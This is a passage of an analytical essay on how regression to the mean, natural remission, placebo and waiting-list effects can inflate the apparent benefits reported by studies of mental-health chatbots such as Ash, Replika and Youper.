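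Most people who use chatbots for support may not be in crisis. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite a survey in which 17.2% of college students had used ChatGPT for mental-health support, especially for general stress, anxiety and problems with other people. Presumably these low points are shallower than crises, and the recovery from them is smaller.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later increased their use of social chatbots, which supports the idea that people arrive when they feel worse. On a separate one-question measure of emotional isolation, increased use also predicted increased loneliness later. Participants were surveyed only four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are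 Like Potato Chips*, so the study couldn't detect a dip that lasts a few weeks.

### Temporary dip or lasting condition

The mood model assumes that a low score is unusual for the person who reports it, but some users' usual mood is 3. They open the app at 3, and their expected mood four weeks later is still 3. If 40% of an app's new users had dipped from 6 to 3 and the other 60% were always at 3, the average improvement without help would be about 1 point instead of 2.6, even though the starting scores would be the same. Only measurements from before users joined can distinguish the two groups. The Ash study, whose participants began with an average life satisfaction of 4.96 out of 10, has no such measurements.

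Lundqvist, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *Work disability status following routine mental health treatment*, used Norwegian benefit records to follow 2,609 outpatients from a year before treatment to a year after it began. The share on sick leave or other medical benefits rose from 20.1% to 37.8% at the start of treatment, then fell to 32.4% a year later. Less than a third of the rise had reversed by then, so for many of these patients the decline was not brief.

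Individual patients' histories differed widely from the average. About 46% stayed in work throughout, while 11% moved steadily from work or short-term sick leave to long-term benefits. Recovery was also more complete in services for mild to moderate problems, which people can contact directly and which aim to start treatment within two weeks. Specialist services required a referral, and the average wait was 57 days. Absence rose by about 27 days in both settings between the earliest half-year and the first half-year after treatment. In the following half-year, it fell by 11.6 days in the services for mild to moderate problems and by 4.6 days in specialist services. Differences in severity may explain part of this gap.

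A person's mood may recover long before their benefit status changes, because Norwegian sick leave can last 52 weeks and the allowance that follows it can last three years. These benefit records therefore probably make low points look longer than they were. They also come from patients in formal care, who may differ from people who download an app.

Data from before people enter treatment do not establish how they would have fared without it. Kausto, Gluschkoff and colleagues (2022), in *Psychotherapy and change in mental health-related work disability*, followed 10,436 people in Finland from three years before they started psychotherapy to four years after. Work disability related to depression or anxiety dropped to 20% below the level predicted by the earlier trend, and its later slope was also much lower. But if the earlier rise partly reflected people approaching a temporary low point,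 disability would have started to fall even without psychotherapy. Projecting the earlier trend forward assumes that people would have kept getting worse, so it can overstate the benefit even more than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, which assumes that they would have stayed at their low point.

### People who are still getting worse, or already better

In the mood model, people below their usual level improve on average, because new events are as likely to be good as bad. But real people often know that worse is coming. A student may install a chatbot three weeks before exams, or an employee when redundancies are announced. Their mood would fall further without help, so a chatbot that softened the fall could look useless or harmful. Other people seek help once the worst is over and they have the energy. They would have kept improving anyway, but the chatbot gets credit for the rest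 of their recovery.

The table gives an example of each case, assuming the chatbot doesn't help. Three weeks after starting, the person who is still getting worse reaches a low of 3. The person who is already recovering reached the same low one week before starting.

| Situation at the start | Usual mood | Mood at start | Expected mood after four weeks | Change | Effect on the chatbot's apparent benefit |
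|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the bottom of a dip | 6 | 3.0 | 5.6 | +2.6 | Overstated |
| Already recovering | 6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | +1.6 | Overstated |
| Lasting low mood | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Little or none |
| Still getting worse | 6 | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.8 | Understated |

Some patients keep getting worse after they seek help. In *The association of sociodemographic characteristics with work disability trajectories*, a study of 3,605 Finnish psychotherapy patients, 7.4% belonged to a group whose work disability rose as therapy began and then stayed high. Another 9.1% started with raised work disability, which declined from the second year of therapy, and 72.2% had very little work disability at any point.

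Chatbot users may include a similar group. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Reddit posts by 3,451 users of the companion chatbot Replika from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. Relative to matched people who used other AI tools or none, their posts afterwards expressed more depression, loneliness and suicidal thinking. A brief dip around the first forum post can't easily explain this, because the decline would fall in the first year and the recovery in the second, making both years look worse by about the same amount.

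Replika may have made these users worse, or they may have turned to it early in a longer decline that would have continued without it. They may also have written more openly after joining a forum where people discuss such feelings. Matching users on their past posts can't fully separate these explanations, because people with similar posts may later face different problems. The start date is also uncertain, because a user's first post about Replika may come long after their first conversation with it.

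## How much people improve without the chatbot

Estimates of how people do without a chatbot come mainly from studies of untreated depression and from the control groups of trials. Many participants in both improve, through remission of an episode, regression to the mean, or the effects of attention and expectation.

### Separating the three causes

A single trial could separate these causes by measuring everyone twice, a few days apart, and then randomly assigning them to the chatbot, a digital placebo or no treatment. Suppose the average PHQ-9 score is 16 at the first measurement and 15 at the second. Eight weeks later it is 13 without treatment, 12 with the digital placebo and 10 with the chatbot. The chatbot group's six-point improvement then divides as follows.

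| Comparison | Points | What the difference mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| First score and second score, a few days apart | 1 | Regression to the mean |
| Second score and untreated group's score at eight weeks | 2 | Natural recovery and outside events |
| Untreated group and digital placebo group | 1 | Attention and expectation |
| Digital placebo group and chatbot group | 2 | The chatbot's content |

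The boundary between the first two rows is not sharp. A low mood that lasts three weeks improves little in a few days, so most of the recovery would fall in the second row, even if the person never had a depressive illness. To count remissions, researchers would also need to interview people at the start and end to check whether they meet the criteria for depression.

Published estimates usually come from simpler designs. According to *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, trials with treated, placebo and untreated groups suggest that spontaneous variation accounts for about 35% of the treatment effect in depression. An earlier meta-analysis of face-to-face supportive therapy, which Tong and colleagues cite, attributed nearly a third of the improvement to spontaneous remission and nearly half to nonspecific factors. For a six-point improvement, the meta-analysis's shares would be about 2 and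 3 points, leaving about 1 for the therapy's particular techniques. The "spontaneous" share in such estimates probably includes regression to the mean, because both regression and actual remission improve an untreated group's scores.

### Remission without treatment

*Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (Whiteford, Harris and colleagues, 2013) combined 19 studies in a statistical model. It estimated that 23% of adults with untreated depression in primary care reach remission within three months, 32% within six and 53% within twelve. Children and adolescents were more likely to reach remission, while older adults and people on trial waiting lists were less likely. The samples may have contained too many mild and moderate cases, so the rates may not apply to severe depression.

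A later review, *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?* (Mekonen, Ford and colleagues, 2022), found less recovery in the short term. It pooled the waiting-list groups of 16 trials and estimated that 12.5% of people had recovered (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 18.0%).

Part of the gap comes from the length of follow-up, which was a median of eight weeks for the waiting-list groups and three months for the primary-care estimate. If people recovered at a steady rate, 23% at three months would mean about 15% at eight weeks, which is within the later review's confidence interval.

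The rest may come from who took part. People who join a therapy trial have often been unwell long enough to look for treatment, and the trial doesn't count those who recover before enrolment. Primary-care samples can include people whose episodes would have ended before they sought specialist help. Being on a waiting list might also slow recovery, though researchers still dispute this.

The estimates are closer over longer periods. An earlier conference version of the second review, *What is the untreated remission or natural recovery rate*, also included four studies that followed untreated people outside trials. It found remission in 11.4% of people within three months and 49.2% in studies lasting six months or more. The 49.2% is close to the 53% at one year, but some of those studies may have lasted much longer than a year, since the review included follow-ups of up to six years.

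About half of young people also recover within a year. Roach, Stanislaus Sureshkumar and colleagues (2023), in *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety*, found five studies with 1,011 untreated participants, aged 12 to 19 at the start. The pooled recovery rate was 54%, and the individual studies ranged from 47% to 64%. The only study that reported on anxiety had a rate of 48%.

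All five studies recruited through schools or other places of education, and most relied on questionnaires. They may therefore have included some students who were just having a bad week and whose scores would have fallen anyway. Roach and colleagues point out an opposite bias, since a survey on a single date tends to miss short episodes and catch long ones. More than 54% of young people with new symptoms may therefore recover within a year. Some of those who had recovered at one year may also have relapsed later.

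These rates count only people who cross a threshold. Before-and-after change also includes smaller improvements, and the control groups of trials are more informative about those.

### Control groups in digital trials

Tong and colleagues combined 107 randomised trials of digital treatments for depression, with 11,803 control participants. The table gives the within-group effect sizes for the control groups, where positive numbers mean improvement. A dash means there were too few groups for an estimate.

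| Control participants | Up to 8 weeks | 9–24 weeks | 25–48 weeks | Over 48 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Waiting list | 0.23 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Usual care | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Information | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.41 | – |
| Sham program | 0.46 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Active control | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.65 | – |
| Monitoring only | – | 0.52 | – | – |
| Mild symptoms at start | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.47 | – |
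| Moderate symptoms at start | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Severe symptoms at start | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

Information groups received material such as leaflets or web pages on top of their usual care. Sham programs were digital placebos. People in active control groups did something that might help, such as writing exercises or joining a discussion forum. Monitoring groups only answered frequent questions about their symptoms, as users of many mood apps do. The monitoring groups' improvement of 0.52 is based on only 192 people in four groups.

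With a standard deviation of 5 points, the overall figure of 0.36 equals 1.8 points on the PHQ-9, or 30% of the six-point improvement in the example. The figure for 9 to 24 weeks equals 2.7 points, and the figure for 25 to 48 weeks equals about 4. These conversions are rough because only 40% of the trials used the PHQ-9.

The columns cover different sets of control groups, so the increase over time does not show the same people getting steadily better. The first column includes 72 control groups. The third includes only 24, of which at most one is a waiting list and a much larger share are usual-care groups. Publication bias, the tendency for some results to go unpublished, may also inflate the later figures. After adjusting for it, Tong and colleagues estimated the improvement at 0.40 for 9 to 24 weeks and 0.57 for 25 to 48 weeks.

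Many control participants were getting treatment. An average of 45% were taking antidepressants in the trials that reported this. Usual care was especially hard to interpret, because only two of the 44 studies that used it described what patients received. The large usual-care improvement at 25 to 48 weeks is therefore a poor estimate of natural recovery, though it may be a reasonable guide to how chatbot users would do without the chatbot if they could still see a doctor.

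The waiting-list figure of 0.23 is closer to an estimate of recovery without help because, in clinical settings, the review counted a group as a waiting list only if its members could not get other professional treatment in the meantime. An average improvement of 0.23, or about 1.2 points, could mean that everyone improved by about a point, or that one person in eight recovered fully, falling from 16 to 6, and no one else changed.

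Regression to the mean could also account for all of it. Tong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.59 between starting and later scores, the median from 123 earlier studies. In the illustrative PHQ-9 population used above (mean 8, standard deviation 5.5, cutoff 10), a correlation of 0.59 among the people admitted corresponds to about 0.8 in the whole population, because the cutoff narrows the spread of starting scores. Regression to the mean would then lower the admitted group's average by about 1.15 points, or an effect size of 0.23 when divided by the 5 points used for the other conversions here. The close match is partly luck, since the trials used various questionnaires and cutoffs, but it is a reason not to add the two estimates together.

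The results by severity also fit regression to the mean. Within eight weeks, groups with severe symptoms improved by 0.57, while those with mild symptoms improved by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Another possible explanation, suggested in the review, is that people with mild symptoms had little room to improve.

### Digital placebos

*Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30 blinded trials that measured depression with the PHQ-9. Digital placebo groups improved by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59).

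Most of these placebos replaced the active content with something neutral, such as general information on health and lifestyle. Others removed it, leaving only a survey and a short introductory video, for example. A few substituted an unrelated treatment or offered a weaker version of the tested one. Improvement averaged 0.54 with replaced content, 0.40 with removed content and 0.15 with unrelated treatments, but these differences could be due to chance. Some of the placebo programs may themselves have helped. One taught sleep hygiene to people with insomnia, and Hosono and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a placebo could include low-intensity treatments.

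Improvement depended much more on who took part. It was 0.69 standard deviations in trials of people with diagnosed psychiatric disorders, 0.55 in people with other illnesses and 0.30 in people who were not patients. Improvement was also greater in trials with higher starting scores, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each extra PHQ-9 point, so a trial whose participants started at 16 would be expected to show 0.3 more than one whose participants started at 10. Diagnosis and starting score each made a difference when the analysis included both, and together they explained about half of the variation between trials.

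Regression to the mean would produce a similar slope, though people with higher starting scores may also respond more strongly to a placebo. If all the trials had drawn participants from one population with a standard deviation of 5, regression would add 0.04 standard deviations of improvement per starting point with a correlation of 0.8 between starting and later scores, and 0.08 with a correlation of 0.6. The observed slope of 0.05 is between these values. Hosono and colleagues name regression to the mean and mathematical coupling as possible reasons for the slope, and note that without untreated groups they could not separate the placebo response from the natural course of depression.

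The 0.44 therefore reflects more than the effect of attention and expectation. A rough estimate of that effect is the sham improvement minus the waiting-list improvement in the digital trials of Tong and colleagues. Within eight weeks, this gives 0.46 − 0.23 = 0.23, or a little over 1 point on the PHQ-9. The estimate is uncertain because the two figures come from different trials and have overlapping confidence intervals, and there were only nine sham groups.

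The same team had found a smaller improvement for anxiety. In *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2025), digital placebo groups in 32 trials improved by 0.28 on anxiety questionnaires (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). Improvement was again larger in people with psychiatric diagnoses (0.52) and in groups with higher starting scores.

Anxiety may respond less to digital placebos than depression does, but the two reviews also used different methods. The anxiety review combined three questionnaires, and where a trial had several secondary anxiety measures and no primary one, it used the measure with the smallest placebo improvement, which would lower the average. The confidence intervals for anxiety and depression overlap only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.38. Several trials appear in both reviews, so the two results are not independent.

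### Do waiting lists hold back recovery?

The subtraction above assumes that people on a waiting list improve as much as they would if no one had promised them treatment. In *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, people on a waiting list improved less. A nocebo effect is a worse outcome caused by what people expect. The odds of response, usually defined as a halving of symptoms, were 2.9 times as high for people told they would get no treatment as for people on a waiting list.

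Several things could cause this. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013) explain in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* that people may put off changing until their treatment starts. Someone who knows that no treatment is coming has more reason to see a doctor, talk to friends or start exercising. Disappointment at having to wait might also discourage people.

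However, the estimate of 2.9 is weak. Its confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 5.7, and the difference was no longer significant when Furukawa and colleagues tried to adjust for publication bias. The estimate also looks too large. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* found that 16% of people on waiting lists responded, compared with 39% of those in therapy. Multiplying the waiting-list odds by 2.9 would give a response rate of 36% with no treatment, almost as high as with therapy. Using the lower limit of 1.3 would give a more plausible 20%.

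Tong and colleagues describe their waiting-list results as "refuting the previous suspicion of a nocebo effect", because people on waiting lists improved by 0.23 within eight weeks and 0.29 within 9 to 24 weeks. This would rebut a claim that waiting makes people worse than they were at the start, but not the claim that they improve less than they otherwise would. If someone would have improved by 3 points without the waiting list and improves by 1 with it, waiting has reduced their improvement by 2 points, even though they are better than when they started.

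Testing the second claim requires an otherwise similar group that is not waiting for treatment. The digital review had no pure no-treatment groups, so it can't rule out a nocebo effect, as its discussion notes. The discussion also suggests that the effect might apply only to people who want face-to-face therapy.

Other comparisons suggest that waiting lists suppress improvement somewhat, but can't establish it. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, therapy had an advantage of 0.95 over waiting lists and 0.63 over usual care. The therapy groups improved about equally in both sets of trials, by 1.52 and 1.44, so the difference came mainly from the control groups. But people in usual care may improve more because they receive real treatment, not because waiting holds the others back. The difference in improvement between the two kinds of control group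 was also no longer significant after adjustment for publication bias.

Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues later compared trials up to 2019 in *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*. Their analysis again found higher odds of response with no treatment than on a waiting list. It included more evidence than was available in 2014, but most of the difficulty remains, because trials that use different control groups may also recruit different people.

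The most direct test of whether being told to wait affects improvement was a randomised trial of 185 problem drinkers in Toronto. Cunningham and colleagues sent them all the same personalised feedback on their drinking, but told half that this was the treatment and half that it was only information while they waited four weeks for treatment. The three planned measures of drinking showed no overall difference between the groups. On a measure added later, 27.6% of those told they were being treated were drinking within safe limits after four weeks, compared with 13.6% of those told they were waiting.

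The effect of being told to wait seemed to depend on whether people had already begun to change. It made almost no difference to those who had taken the fewest steps. Among those who had taken the most, people who thought they were on a waiting list went on to drink about six more drinks a week than people who thought they had been treated, though they still cut down from 35.5 drinks a week to 21.4. People on a waiting list may therefore improve even if waiting slows their improvement.

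The experiment was small and exploratory, and it studied drinking rather than depression. It also compared people who were waiting with people who believed they had been treated, so the gap could come from a nocebo effect in the first group, a placebo effect in the second, or both. A third group that received the feedback without any mention of treatment or waiting would help separate the two effects. The effect may also be weaker in online studies, according to *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption*, the protocol for a trial among people who seek help on the internet.

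If waiting does suppress recovery, the waiting-list figure of 0.23 is too low an estimate of how much chatbot users would improve without the chatbot, since most of them would not be waiting for anything. The rough estimate for attention and expectation, also 0.23, would then be too high. For example, if people would have improved by 0.33 without a waiting list, that estimate would fall to 0.13. The sham groups' total improvement of 0.46 would stay the same, because those participants were already using a program.

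## What single-group studies of chatbots and apps reported

Researchers who follow a chatbot's users without a comparison group can still compare the users' improvement with that of control groups in other trials. A team from Slingshot AI and two universities did this in a pilot study of the company's chatbot, Ash. They followed people for up to a year and published average scores at each stage, so readers can check the results in some detail.

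### The Ash pilot

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on US adults recruited through adverts on Meta. All 299 people in the final sample scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 at the start and answered at least one later questionnaire. After ten weeks, the within-group effect size was 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety. The average PHQ-9 score was 15.5 at the start, 10.8 after six weeks, 10.2 after ten weeks and 9.4 after a year.

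But 57% of the participants were in a group the researchers call non-responders. Another 37% were improving and 6% were improving rapidly. A statistical model sorted people into these groups by how they changed on four measures: depression, anxiety, social support and behavioural activation (how far people take part in activities instead of avoiding them). The model has no threshold for what counts as a response, so the non-responders may have improved a little. If they improved by an average of 2 points on the PHQ-9, for example, the others would have to improve by an average of more than 9 points to produce the overall average of 5.2.

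The two results also cover different people. Only 159 of the 299 participants answered the PHQ-9 at ten weeks. The model includes all 299 and allows for the possibility that people stopped answering because they were not getting better.

The three groups started with similar scores, so a higher starting score does not explain why some people improved and others did not. Some people may have been in a temporary dip, which is more likely to improve without help, while others had a lasting condition. Medication use fits this explanation, since about 43% of non-responders were taking psychiatric medication, compared with 31% of the improving group and 12% of the rapid improvers. Only the difference between non-responders and rapid improvers was statistically significant.

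### Where the design lets in other improvement

The adverts probably drew many people during a bad spell, when an offer of mental-health support appeals most. The cutoff kept those with high scores, and the researchers used the same scores as the "before" measurement. In the illustrative population used earlier, which averages 8 on the PHQ-9, people who start at 15.5 would fall by 1.5 points if their first and second scores correlated at 0.8, and by 3.0 points if they correlated at 0.6. People who respond to such an advert probably average more than 8, and if they averaged 12, the expected fall would be 0.7 to 1.4 points. Participants could also qualify on either questionnaire, which gave them two chances to enter the study with a temporarily high score.

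The follow-up rule excluded anyone who left before answering a second questionnaire. Among those who stayed, Hull and colleagues found no significant link between symptoms and missing answers, but their estimate was imprecise. Each extra point on a person's last PHQ-9 score was associated with 7% higher odds of not answering, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 18% higher. If the 140 people without a ten-week score had improved by 3 points instead of 5.2, the average improvement would have been 4.2 points and the effect size about 0.75.

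The researchers also excluded 563 potentially fraudulent records from the 1,808 they reviewed. Their checks flagged people who left the question about their main goal blank or typed "idk". This is a sensible precaution against fake accounts, but it may also have removed some real people with little motivation to change.

Many participants had other help. About 24% were in psychotherapy during the study and 37% were taking psychiatric medication. Answering the questionnaires may have had an effect too, because Ash presented them as a way to reflect and track progress, and control groups that only monitored their symptoms also improved.

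Hull and colleagues also point out that few users got worse. They report that 5 of the 217 people who answered at six weeks had deteriorated on the PHQ-9, a much lower rate than they cite for waiting lists. But 82 participants did not answer, and regression to the mean makes deterioration less common in any group that starts with high scores.

### Checking the benchmarks

The paper acknowledges that, without a control group, the improvement may reflect spontaneous remission or placebo effects. But it argues that the results exceed three figures: 16% symptom improvement in the control groups of therapy trials, a placebo effect size of 0.28 for digital interventions, and a spontaneous remission rate of 12.5%. None of these is a good comparison for the depression result.

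The placebo figure of 0.28 comes from the anxiety review by Hosono and colleagues and is a reasonable benchmark for the anxiety result of 0.79. (The citation numbers in this passage seem to be wrong, but the titles in the reference list make the source clear.) In a later review on depression, the same team found an average improvement of 0.44 with digital placebos, and 0.69 among people with diagnosed psychiatric disorders.

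The 12.5% is the share of people on waiting lists who recovered, so it cannot be compared directly with an average change such as 0.93. A roughly comparable share can be estimated from the Ash scores. If the ten-week scores followed a normal curve with the reported mean and standard deviation, about 18% of those who answered would score below 5, the lower limit of mild depression. That is higher than 12.5%, but at the upper end of that estimate's confidence interval (7.8% to 18.0%). The comparison is rough, partly because the trials behind the 12.5% defined recovery in various ways.

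The 16% is probably also a share of people. It likely comes from a meta-analysis of response, remission and deterioration rates, and it matches the waiting-list response rate in the therapy data described earlier, where a response usually means that symptoms halved. Tong and colleagues also mention an average change, an 18% reduction in depression scores among control participants in face-to-face trials. In the Ash pilot, the average PHQ-9 score fell by 5.2 points from 15.5, or 34%. An 18% fall would have been 2.8 points, which leaves about 2.4 points unexplained.

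### What gap remains

Control groups from digital depression trials are a closer comparison when their participants had similar symptoms and were followed for a similar length of time. The Ash participants' average PHQ-9 score of 15.5 is just inside the moderately severe band, so the table shows both the control groups that Tong and colleagues classed as moderate and those they classed as severe. All figures are within-group effect sizes for depression, and positive numbers mean improvement.

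| Time since start | Ash pilot | Controls, moderate symptoms | Controls, severe symptoms | Ash minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| 10 weeks | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| 6 months | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| 12 months | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.09 | −0.11 to 0.20 |

At ten weeks, control participants with similar symptoms had improved 65% to 75% as much as Ash users. The remaining gap of 0.23 to 0.33 equals about 1.3 to 1.8 points on the PHQ-9. By six months there is almost no gap, but this depends on where the review divides its time periods. Six months falls just inside the 25-to-48-week period, and the figures for 9 to 24 weeks would leave a gap of 0.16 to 0.26.

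The gap between Ash users and control groups also depends on other choices. Waiting-list groups improved by 0.29 within 9 to 24 weeks, which would make the gap 0.64. Usual-care groups are a closer match because many Ash users also got other treatment. Those groups improved by 0.65, making the gap 0.28. Against digital placebos, the gap is 0.24 to 0.49. Adjusting the control groups for publication bias would widen the ten-week gap by about 0.15. For anxiety, the gap is 0.51 against the average digital placebo and 0.27 against placebo groups with diagnosed disorders.

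The gap may include a real benefit from the chatbot. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials, reports an advantage of about 0.5 for depression for chatbots of that type, and the gap is no larger than that. But a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between separate studies could also arise because one study recruited people at a worse moment or lost more of those who did not improve.

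### The same chatbot without a symptom cutoff

A second study of Ash found much smaller changes. Van Swearingen and colleagues followed 1,284 new users for four weeks in 2026 and did not require a minimum level of symptoms. Higher scores are better on all the measures in the table.

| Measure | Scale | Start | Week 4 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0–10 | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
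| Satisfaction with relationships | 1–9 | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality | 0–10 | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 0–7 | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |

The lack of a cutoff is one likely reason for the smaller effects, but the studies differ in other ways. Life satisfaction may change more slowly than symptoms, and people had four weeks to improve instead of ten. They also answered the first questionnaire after their first session and up to a week after joining, when natural recovery or the first conversation might already have raised their scores. In the mood model described earlier, someone who took the full week to answer would appear to improve by 1.4 points instead of 2.6.

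Even the small changes could occur without the chatbot. The published analysis implies a correlation of about 0.53 between life satisfaction at the start and at week 4. Van Swearingen and colleagues give 6.7 as the average life satisfaction across countries. If the users were typical of such a population but had joined at a low point, regression to the mean would raise their average by 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 observed. Many of them probably have persistently low satisfaction, so this estimate is too high for the whole group. But regression would still account for the full 0.5 points if the users came from a population that averages 6.0.

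The study also required participants to answer at week 4, and they used Ash more than a random sample of users did. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and the possibility of regression to the mean or natural recovery, and they describe their explanations for the improvement as hypotheses. They also checked for a possible harm, an inflated view of oneself, and found no change (2.19 at the start and 2.18 at week 4, on a 1 to 4 scale).

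Another app without a cutoff produced a similar result. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* (Metaxa, Liverpool and colleagues, 2025) analysed optional questionnaires in an app that teaches emotional awareness through stories and lessons. Users started with an average PHQ-9 score of 9.9 and improved by 1.3 points. The follow-up came an average of 74 days after joining. Only 787 of 3,237 users answered a second time. They could choose when to do so, and people who feel better may be more inclined to check their progress.

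### A steep fall, then a plateau

In several of these studies, most of the improvement happened soon after people joined. The published models of the Ash pilot imply that about 3.4 points of the 4.7-point improvement in PHQ-9 scores by six weeks came in the first two weeks. The average score changed little between ten weeks and a year, even though use of the chatbot dropped sharply. Participants sent an average of 82 messages a week during the first six weeks and 12 a week from then until six months. Only 35% used Ash in the second half of the year.

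The pattern is older than the current generation of chatbots. Studies of ordinary users go back at least to a 2018 evaluation of the chatbot Wysa. *Acceptability and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Therapy for Anxiety and Depression (Youper)* (Mehta, Niles and colleagues, 2021) reports the pattern in users of the app Youper, whose symptoms improved in the first two weeks. Over the next two weeks, anxiety stayed at its new level and depression rose very slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations. Mehta and colleagues called for a randomised trial.

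Distress followed a similar course over three months among users of Soluna, a free support platform for young people in California. Soluna offers self-help tools, a moderated forum and sessions with human coaches, but it is not a chatbot. Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users*, surveyed users aged 14 to 17 with a ten-question distress scale from 0 to 40, where higher is worse. Among the 124 who answered at the start and again at one month, the average fell from 21.3 to 16.5. Those who completed all three surveys showed no significant further change between one and three months.

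The researchers suggest that the plateau may have occurred because users gained something early and kept it, for instance through a moment of insight, or because they stopped using the platform and so stopped improving. They also describe crisis-timed help-seeking, in which participants may have been unusually distressed when they started using Soluna and then returned to their more typical level.

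This last explanation predicts the timing well. In the mood model, 60% of any gap from a person's usual level remains after each week, so about 87% of the recovery is complete after four weeks and little is left for the following two months. The first two weeks account for 67% of the recovery made by week six, compared with roughly 72% in the Ash pilot. If 80% of the gap remained each week, the first two weeks would account for 49%. A treatment with a fast, lasting effect would produce the same curve, so the curve does not show which explanation is correct.

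The platform may not account for all of the improvement in the Soluna study. At one month, 27 of 136 respondents said they had only looked around and had not yet used any feature. In the past month, 48 of 135 had seen a mental-health professional more than once, 30 of them outside Soluna. The research team also contacted participants whose answers suggested a risk of self-harm and made safety plans with some of them, which may have helped.

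Early improvement also makes other results harder to interpret. In the Ash pilot, people who reported a good working relationship with the chatbot at week 2 had improved more by week 6. Hull and colleagues suggest this relationship as a possible mechanism of improvement. But much of the improvement had probably occurred by the time people rated the relationship, and those who already felt better may have rated the chatbot more favorably.

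### Larger gains among the worst-off

In Spring Health's two-week pilot, depression improved by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. Graupensperger's model predicted an improvement of 0.29 for people who started at 10 on the PHQ-8, 0.57 at 12.5 and 1.12 at 17.5. The paper notes as a caution that few participants had scores that high, and it lists regression to the mean as a possible cause. But it adds that the improvements appear larger than those usually seen on waiting lists over short periods, especially among people with more severe symptoms.

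This defence is weak for the group as a whole. Waiting-list groups in digital trials improved by 0.23 within eight weeks, and control groups of all kinds by 0.36. A small divisor also inflates the pilot's 0.32, because the analysis left out people who started below 5, which narrowed the spread of starting scores to 4.1 points. Dividing the 1.3-point improvement by 5, as elsewhere in these comparisons, gives 0.26. In the pilot's favour, its participants had only two weeks to improve. They also came from a paid panel of app testers, so fewer of them should have joined in a crisis. The predicted gain for severe symptoms exceeds the control-group figures, but, as shown earlier, regression to the mean could also produce larger gains among people with more severe symptoms.

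In the Soluna study, users who started with elevated distress improved by 6.1 points in the first month, compared with 4.8 points for all users. Based on the published averages, distress rose slightly among the 23 users who started below the threshold for elevated distress, from about 10.8 to 11.7.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers shows both halves of the pattern more clearly. In *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025) studied an app with a chatbot that five schools introduced to students in class. Because the schools chose the date, fewer students should have started at a low point. Among the 85 students with scores at the start and after three months, average distress hardly changed, from 14.7 to 14.1 on the same 40-point scale. The 42 with elevated distress improved from 21.0 to 17.7, while the other 43, by subtraction,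 got worse, from about 8.5 to 10.5. Ten students improved by at least 7.9 points, and nine worsened by at least that much.

The app would seem helpful if we looked only at the distressed students and harmful if we looked only at the others. Regression to the mean explains both results even if the app had no effect. Alongside might still have helped some of the distressed students, but their improvement is poor evidence that it did, because students as a whole changed very little.

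The Soluna paper suggests that Soluna's users may have improved more than Alongside's because they had human coaches and a community. The way people joined could also explain the difference. Soluna's users found the platform for themselves, and 79% of them started with elevated distress, compared with about half of the Alongside students. After three months, the gap between Alongside students who started with high distress and those who started with low distress had shrunk to 58% of its original size. If Soluna's users had come from a similar population and moved towards its average at the same rate, their distress would have fallen by about 2.9 of the 5.2 points observed. This estimate is rough because the two groups differ in age and background.

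### More improvement among frequent users

In some of these studies, people who used the app more often improved more. In the functioning study of Ash, users who were active on more days had better scores at week 4 than users who started at the same level but were active on fewer days. Ten extra active days were associated with a life satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher. The relationship was weak, explaining about 1% of the remaining variation. The number of messages people sent did not predict any of the four outcomes in the table.

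Feeling better may help people use the app regularly, so improvement could cause use rather than result from it. The in-app questionnaire may also make infrequent users look worse than daily users even if their usual mood is the same, because someone who opens Ash only when upset will answer on a bad day, while someone who opens it every day will answer on an ordinary one. Other differences between people, such as a stable routine or more free time, could affect both use and wellbeing.

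The Ash pilot's result on use and depression is easy to misread. Its text reports that greater use went with larger falls in depression in the improving group, with a coefficient of −1.30, but that coefficient is the difference between the improving group's slope and the non-responders' slope. Among non-responders, each standard deviation of extra use in a fortnight went with a PHQ-9 change that was 0.8 points worse. Adding the two figures gives a change only 0.5 points better for the improving group, and the same calculation for anxiety gives almost exactly zero.

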